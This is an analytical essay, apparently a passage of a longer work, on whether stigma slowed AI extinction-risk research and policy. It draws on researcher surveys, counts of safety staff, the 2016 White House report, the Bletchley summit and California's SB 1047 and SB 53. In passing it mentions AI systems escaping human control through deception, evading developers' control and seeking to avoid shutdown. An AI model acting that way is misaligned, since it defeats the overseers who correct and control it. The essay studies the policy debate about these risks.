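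Between 2016 and 2023, researchers became far more willing to talk about extinction in public, but their median estimate of the risk did not change, so it does not explain why they started speaking up. Weakening stigma could explain it. So could the expectation that high-level machine intelligence would arrive sooner. Respondents moved their forecast 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after hardly changing it in the previous six years, and a 5% risk is more pressing in the 2040s than in the 2060s. A few famous people also changed their minds, which would have greatly affected public debate without changing the median.

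### How far to trust the 5%

Thomas Dietterich, who had sat on the 2009 panel, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume somebody would eventually build high-level machine intelligence. He also doubted that most people who answered had done a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

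AI Impacts has taken money from funders in effective altruism, and critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. It has a fairly strong defence against that suspicion. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, the survey first mentioned extinction on its third page, and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median estimate was still 5%.

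For comparison, people who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a similar question before the event started. A self-selected audience gives answers roughly like these, and the AI Impacts sample did not.

However, the same defence also supports Dietterich's other complaint. If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject also answer 5%, then 5% may be what people write when they are asked about extinction and think zero is too confident. Many researchers distrust abstract arguments without data, and they may have no settled belief behind the number. That would explain why half of a profession could give such an answer and carry on working as before. The surveys are good evidence that researchers did not rule out the danger, but much weaker evidence that they were privately alarmed.

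Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, thinks they are worthwhile for this alone: they show that some people who work in AI do worry about existential risk. People had often said that nobody in the field did, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it were true.

### The thing that worries them most

Researchers give a very different impression when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024 and sorted the answers to this question by hand.

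Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Another 4% worried about alignment and control, which partly overlaps with the warnings, but the two categories are small even when combined. Asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. From a list of harms, the researchers' top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime, which were also the British public's top three.

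O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object to AI Impacts asking researchers for probabilities, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey had a lower response rate than its own, 4% against 15%. The UCL team reports 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited.

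The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something that is already happening. But a researcher's main worry probably influences their choice of work more than their estimate of the chance of extinction does. If only 3% put extinction first in 2024, after Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others had made the subject respectable, then many researchers would have chosen other work in 2014 even without stigma.

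One respondent said they were not worried about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI", such as HAL 9000 or Skynet. They were bothered by how people use much stupider systems for their own benefit. The respondent had films in mind, but also had a serious reason for caring about something else.

### Did researchers misjudge one another?

Demonstrating pluralistic ignorance requires asking people both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think. AI Impacts asks only the first question in its surveys. Julian Michael and colleagues asked both in a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers. About 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

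Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views. For example, they greatly overestimated how many believed that making existing systems larger would solve practical problems. This makes pluralistic ignorance about catastrophe more believable, since researchers who misjudge each other on a question they argue about constantly could easily do so on one they avoid. But the mismatches that Michael and colleagues singled out concerned technical matters such as scale, benchmarks and linguistic structure, so they are not evidence that anyone underestimated colleagues' fear of catastrophe.

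The 36% who agreed were a large minority, so a worried researcher in 2022 may have had more support than they realised. Most of their colleagues still disagreed with them, at least about a catastrophe on that scale.

The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement wanted worried researchers to see how many others shared their concerns. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate as automated research speeds up. A belief is common knowledge only if everyone knows that the others hold it too, and a public list of names shows them this in a way that private conversations don't.

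By then researchers were speaking openly about the risks. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This shows that caution about the field's own progress was no longer an eccentric position within it, though the survey doesn't measure how many researchers feared extinction, since people can also want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks.

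### How many people did the work

Stephen McAleese has made the most useful counts of AI safety researchers. He lists organisations that work explicitly on AI safety and estimates how many full-time staff each has. He estimated that there were about 400 people in 2022, roughly 300 of them in technical research and the rest in areas such as policy. In 2025 there were about 1,100, some 600 of them technical. Private funders expected to more than triple their giving in 2026, so the number is probably higher now.

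The method misses professors who spend part of their time on the subject, and its result depends on who counts as working on safety at a large company. But the count would be small under almost any definition. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 different authors on the AI papers they sampled from. Six hundred technical researchers would be fewer than one for every 250 of those authors.

Counting papers gives a larger share. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which uses software to identify safety papers, estimated that about 2% of AI papers between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. Its definition includes work on making ordinary systems reliable and understandable, which a researcher could do without thinking about extinction.

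If stigma had been holding people back, its weakening could explain the rapid growth after 2022, but so could the arrival of jobs that hadn't existed before. Most of the new posts exist because funders and companies paid for them, and these counts leave out people who wanted a post but didn't have one.

### Ordinary reasons to work on something else

In 2013 a student who wanted to study loss of control had almost nowhere to go. MIRI was small and outside the university system, hardly any professors supervised such work, and nobody had yet listed practical problems to work on, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did in 2016. The rush of applicants for grants funded by Elon Musk in 2015 suggests that a shortage of jobs kept researchers away more than fear did, although some of the winning projects had little to do with catastrophe.

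Deep learning also attracted researchers because systems that had never worked were suddenly working, and companies were hiring the people who understood them. Someone who expected human-level machines around 2060, as the median respondent to a 2016 survey did, could reasonably leave their dangers to a later generation.

Many researchers did not know the arguments, and some still don't. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

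Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining the basics better. That would help if ignorance keeps people unconcerned, but the causation could run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Stigma could produce the same pattern. A researcher who has heard that a subject is for cranks will not read about it, and will later say, truthfully, that the arguments never seemed convincing. So a subject's reputation can contribute to lack of interest and sincere disagreement, even when the person never felt any pressure.

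Krueger provides good evidence of ridicule in the early years, and it very likely deterred at least some people. But the shortage of jobs, the distant dates predicted for advanced AI and the appeal of deep learning would have kept the number of safety researchers low even if the field had been friendlier. Stigma probably mattered most for people who were already worried about AI but undecided about working on safety, and there may have been few of them before 2016.

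### The people who came anyway

If a subject damages reputations, the people who work on it will tend to be those who care least about reputation. As a master's student, Krueger argued at length with one of his supervisors in front of the whole laboratory, when most students would have stopped after an email or two.

Such people can be useful to a neglected field because they will keep working on a problem that their colleagues consider silly. But their indifference to colleagues' opinions can also lead them to ignore colleagues who are right. Karnofsky complained about one form of this problem, the Singularity Institute's high opinion of itself. A field made up of such people may also be bad at the slow, dull work of winning over a department. Members of the Future of Humanity Institute said their own institute was bad at this.

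Self-selection also affects what AI safety experts can tell outsiders. In early 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people working on long-term questions about AI at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI itself. He found that 91% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI systems not doing what their operators intended would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey of ordinary machine learning researchers, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The questions differ, and safety specialists know the arguments better than other researchers do, but some gap of this kind is inevitable when hardly anyone enters the field without already believing in the danger.

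## Did it keep the warnings out of policy?

Officials can discuss a danger, say publicly that it worries them, or make binding rules for companies about it. A reputation as fringe speculation could block any one of these without blocking the others. The US government was discussing AI catastrophe by 2016, and many governments said in 2023 that it concerned them, but they have made very few binding rules about it.

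### The White House report of 2016

In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of its science and technology council. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the passages on long-term risk. The committee explained the intelligence explosion neutrally and gave human extinction as the worst outcome of losing control of AI. It then said the scenario "has long been the subject of science fiction stories", and contrasted it with the more positive view of "many researchers", who expected AI systems to be helpers and teammates.

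The committee concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its main reason, which had nothing to do with fiction, was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems AI was already causing, and fund research on the longer-term ones. It also agreed with private-sector experts that AI as capable as a person at every kind of thinking was at least decades away.

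That argument fails if there is a policy that makes sense for catastrophe but not for ordinary problems. A limit on training the most powerful systems would be one, but in 2016 hardly any system was worth limiting, so someone who considered the warnings respectable could have reached the same conclusion. The committee still recommended tracking experts' forecasts over time, and it discussed the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. MIRI called the result "very promising".

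Some groups that answered the White House's request for comments were much harsher. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios "belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce told officials that fears of rogue AI depended on machines becoming sentient, though the more careful warnings had never depended on that. A computing society's AI group complained about "celebrity non-experts". AAAI, the scientific society behind the 2009 panel, said most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Nick Bostrom described it, and blamed prominent people from other disciplines for spreading the idea. In the same submission, it asked for a new, funded discipline of AI safety engineering.

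The two scientific societies' submissions are boundary-work of the monopoly kind, addressed directly to policymakers. They seem to have had limited effect, since the committee's wording was milder than theirs. Not everyone in industry joined in, either. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that human-level AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

President Obama told *Wired* that if such a system was coming, later generations would "see it coming and figure it out". Seth Baum (2016), who studies catastrophic risks, wrote that month in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI policy was weak because AI companies paid so well that few experts went to work for governments. That shortage of expertise would have held back rules on biased software just as much as rules on superintelligence.

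In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, the Biden White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Wang points out that "safety" in that document meant preventing unintended harm such as discrimination, partly through independent audits.

### From laughter to Bletchley

On 30 March 2023, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. She answered soberly and pointed to the Blueprint. The reporter then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an expert from MIRI, who had written that without an indefinite halt "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House transcript records that Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed.

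Krueger, in *Facing AI extinction*, wrote that Jean-Pierre could not suppress her laughter when someone asked whether the worry was "crazy". In the transcript, she laughed one question earlier and attributed it to the reporter's delivery. When he asked whether the claim was crazy, she said that the government had a comprehensive process in place, and shortly afterwards that "we are taking this very seriously". But she also thanked him for "the drama", and the next reporter introduced a question about an American journalist detained in Russia as "a little more serious topic". The exchange is good evidence of how the claim sounded to political journalists that spring, but poor evidence of the administration's policy.

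Seven months later, Britain held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The week before, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement of that May and said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet, and that some experts thought it would never happen. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and problems of control, but did not mention extinction.

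The technology barely changed between the briefing and the summit. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before Jean-Pierre laughed, and it was still the leading public model when the delegates arrived at Bletchley. The people giving the warning changed more. In March it came from an institute that few politicians had heard of, which demanded an indefinite stop. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies gave their warning in May, with no specific demand. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit in June. Sunak said that leaders had to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" were warning them.

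This is about as close as the history comes to a case in which different people gave the warnings while the AI systems stayed the same, and it suggests that disrepute had been part of the problem. The comparison isn't clean, because Jean-Pierre was answering a jokey question, while Sunak was giving a prepared speech for a different government. Officials may also have needed those months to take in what GPT-4 could do. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reported that President Biden had by then described an Oval Office meeting on whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning".

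Despite his concern, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Ministers listed the results for the UK Parliament as a testing institute, a scientific report led by Bengio, and safety policies that companies had agreed to publish. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, judged the progress "limited, but meaningful".

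Biden went slightly further with an executive order, signed two days before the summit, that required companies to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. The order's list of dangerous abilities included escaping human control through deception, so a binding American rule now contained a form of the loss-of-control claim.

The Carnegie Endowment objected that the summit was about "safety" instead of democracy, privacy or labour, and that leaders were relying on disputed assumptions about superintelligence. Vice President Kamala Harris, who attended, asked whether explicit deepfakes were not existential for a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with them. The British magazine Spiked (2023) again used guilt by association. It declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster", traced the summit to "cranky, esoteric fringe ideologies", and listed the seven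 movements in the TESCREAL acronym.

### The fight over SB 1047

The first big test of whether stated concern would become law was California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps to prevent such harm, and be able to shut down any copy still in their possession.

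KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that prominent industry figures who opposed the bill were calling the risks science fiction, including some who had raised safety concerns themselves a year before. One opponent, quoted in The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech*, blamed an "illusion of 'existential risks'" on "a handful of delusional think tanks". More opponents made the argument politely. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the harms were "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, an objection that any law meant to prevent the first case will face.

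The most careful opponent was Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives. In a letter released by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren complained that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Most of the letter raised objections that don't depend on the danger being fictional. It argued that the bill relied on testing standards that did not exist yet, would discourage companies from sharing their models openly, and might drive them out of California.

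In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener objected that opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" with far-fetched fears "a-la 'Terminator'". But he did not defend those fears. He wrote that the debate about existential risk was "not the focus of this legislation", and that the bill was about engineered diseases and attacks on the power grid. A lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement and co-sponsored the bill, likewise told KQED that people could support the bill without believing in an AI terminator. Yet the bill also covered mass casualties caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, which is close to loss of control. Its supporters evidently thought it better not to mention that part, and this is probably the clearest effect the "doomer" label had on the episode.

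The legislature passed the bill anyway. At an event afterward, Newsom said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He also said of California's lead in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that."

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September with a message that does not mention science fiction. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. His main objection was to the size threshold, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Strictly speaking, that objection supports a broader law rather than no law. He also wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

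But Newsom did use some of the opponents' language. Lofgren had written that she supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same eight words when he praised the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. Both may have picked up the phrase somewhere else. Asking for evidence is also fairer than calling something a film plot, because a supporter can try to provide the evidence.

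Andrew Ng, who in 2015 had compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars, treated the veto as a vindication. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, he called for rules based on "science, not science-fiction" and quoted Newsom's lines about evidence but omitted those about not waiting for a catastrophe.

The label was present in the campaign, but it is hard to show that it decided the result. Newsom openly stated an economic motive, and members of his own party had raised many practical objections. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) adds that opponents had misdescribed the bill's requirements, including its shutdown rule and which developers it covered. A developer who wrongly feared a perjury charge would have opposed the bill even if the risk had seemed respectable.

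Newsom asked a group of experts to work out what the evidence supported. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whom Ng had thanked for helping to defeat the bill. Wiener returned with a weaker bill, SB 53, which, according to the California State Senate, turned the companies' voluntary safety practices into legal duties. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which include a model evading its developer's control.

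### "Doomers" in Washington

By then the federal government had changed its tone. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the duty to report safety tests. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, a successor to Bletchley, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*).

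David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and a former technology investor, went further and attacked a "doomer industrial complex" funded by Open Philanthropy. The funder told Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view that AI posed unprecedented risks. Asking who pays for a campaign is reasonable, but Sacks's phrase encourages people to discount every warning because of one donor, including warnings from people like Hinton who did not need the money.

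The language changed more than the work did. Under Trump's own AI plan of July 2025, officials were to test advanced models for risks to national security. In 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model because of its hacking ability. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, the renamed British institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety, and within a week it had published a warning about attacks on critical infrastructure. Concerns about misuse could stay in policy under the heading of "security", but concerns about loss of control fitted that heading less well.

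### Two forecasts

Seth Baum had predicted something like this in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He argued that companies that stood to profit from advanced AI would have a strong motive to play down its dangers to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had done by casting doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Baum thought the tactic would work well on superintelligence because the subject was so uncertain and there were already plenty of respected sceptics to quote. He thought most of the scepticism up to then was honest.

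Two years later, Andrew Critch and David Krueger warned in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES) that the subject's association with science fiction could hinder serious discussion.

Baum was right that doubt would become politically useful. NetChoice's letter fits his description closely, and so does Sacks. But Baum was less accurate about who would use doubt. The heads of the companies closest to building superintelligence signed the extinction statement instead of playing down the danger. Some of the most effective doubters did not need a corporate motive. Ng had held the same opinion for nine years, and many critics of the industry shared Lofgren's complaint about neglected present harms.

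The ARCHES warning was more accurate about the words people used than about what governments did. Supporters of SB 1047 distanced themselves from the Terminator, much as Critch and Krueger would have expected. Yet the association with the Terminator did not stop Sunak from talking about superintelligence at the Royal Society three years after the paper. Krueger is also the source of several of the recollections that support the warning, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence for it.

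### Did the warnings suit the industry?

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) uses the tobacco comparison to argue almost the reverse of what Baum expected. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making. In 1953, he writes, cigarette makers agreed to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk up a future catastrophe, which makes the documented harms look small and suggests that only the makers of these systems can control them.

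He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023, but none of them paused. He also notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech that September and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, makes the related argument that existential risk became a central concern in 2023 and often overshadowed material harms. It adds that OpenAI's Sam Altman called regulation "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

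The White House report of October 2016 named extinction among the risks of AI, so Kayser-Bril is wrong that American government documents from that year never listed the collapse of society. He is right that this risk did not drive policy then. He also concedes that the executives probably did not plan the strategy together, so some of them may have meant what they said.

The larger problem is that companies would not have asked for the rules that followed. The EU's AI Act, still under negotiation in 2023, passed the next year with its bans on certain uses in place and additional duties for the most capable general-purpose models. In California, bills on present harms fared better than those on catastrophic ones. Wiener counted more than 50 AI bills in the 2024 session, and Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed over a dozen, on "specific, known risks", in the previous 30 days.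 Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had found little sign that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, and in this case it did not distract the legislature either. It may have done so at summits, because they cover fewer topics than a legislature does.

The critics have a stronger case about attention. Executives who warned of extinction got invitations to Bletchley and a reputation for candour, and gave up very little in return. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, saying such rules should come from the federal government, although Altman had signed the extinction statement and had earlier recommended a licensing system stricter than anything in Wiener's bill. Perhaps the company sincerely preferred federal law. Either way, a warning does a company little harm as long as no rule follows from it. If that is the complaint, it counts against the companies, but it also means the warnings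 had too little influence on the law.

### Concern without rules

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, politicians spoke about extinction in terms that would have been hard to imagine at the 2023 briefing. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". A year earlier Cruz had tried to stop American states from regulating AI. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP wanted to ban developing "out-of-control" models. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

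A proposal has no legal force, and some of the firmest limits on AI that year came from public anger about data centres rather than from warnings of catastrophe. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed data centres, moved to pause or restrict them. The same anger may also have influenced the senators.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement from his office. Sunak had described loss of control as an extreme and unlikely case. Burnham warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction, and promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. But he also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, *Business Quarter* reported. A parliamentary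 committee had asked for such a law in September.

Stigma can't explain that delay, because a prime minister who says such things in public is not afraid of sounding like a crank. Britain has had the same ordinary reasons to wait since 2023: it wants the industry, it doubts that one country can act alone, and nobody has agreed on what a good law would say. Those obstacles hardly mattered before 2023, because almost no one in government had proposed a law. If the association with science fiction weakened the warnings' influence on policy, it most likely did so in those earlier years, when officials could have been building the expertise and testing standards that Lofgren found missing in 2024.
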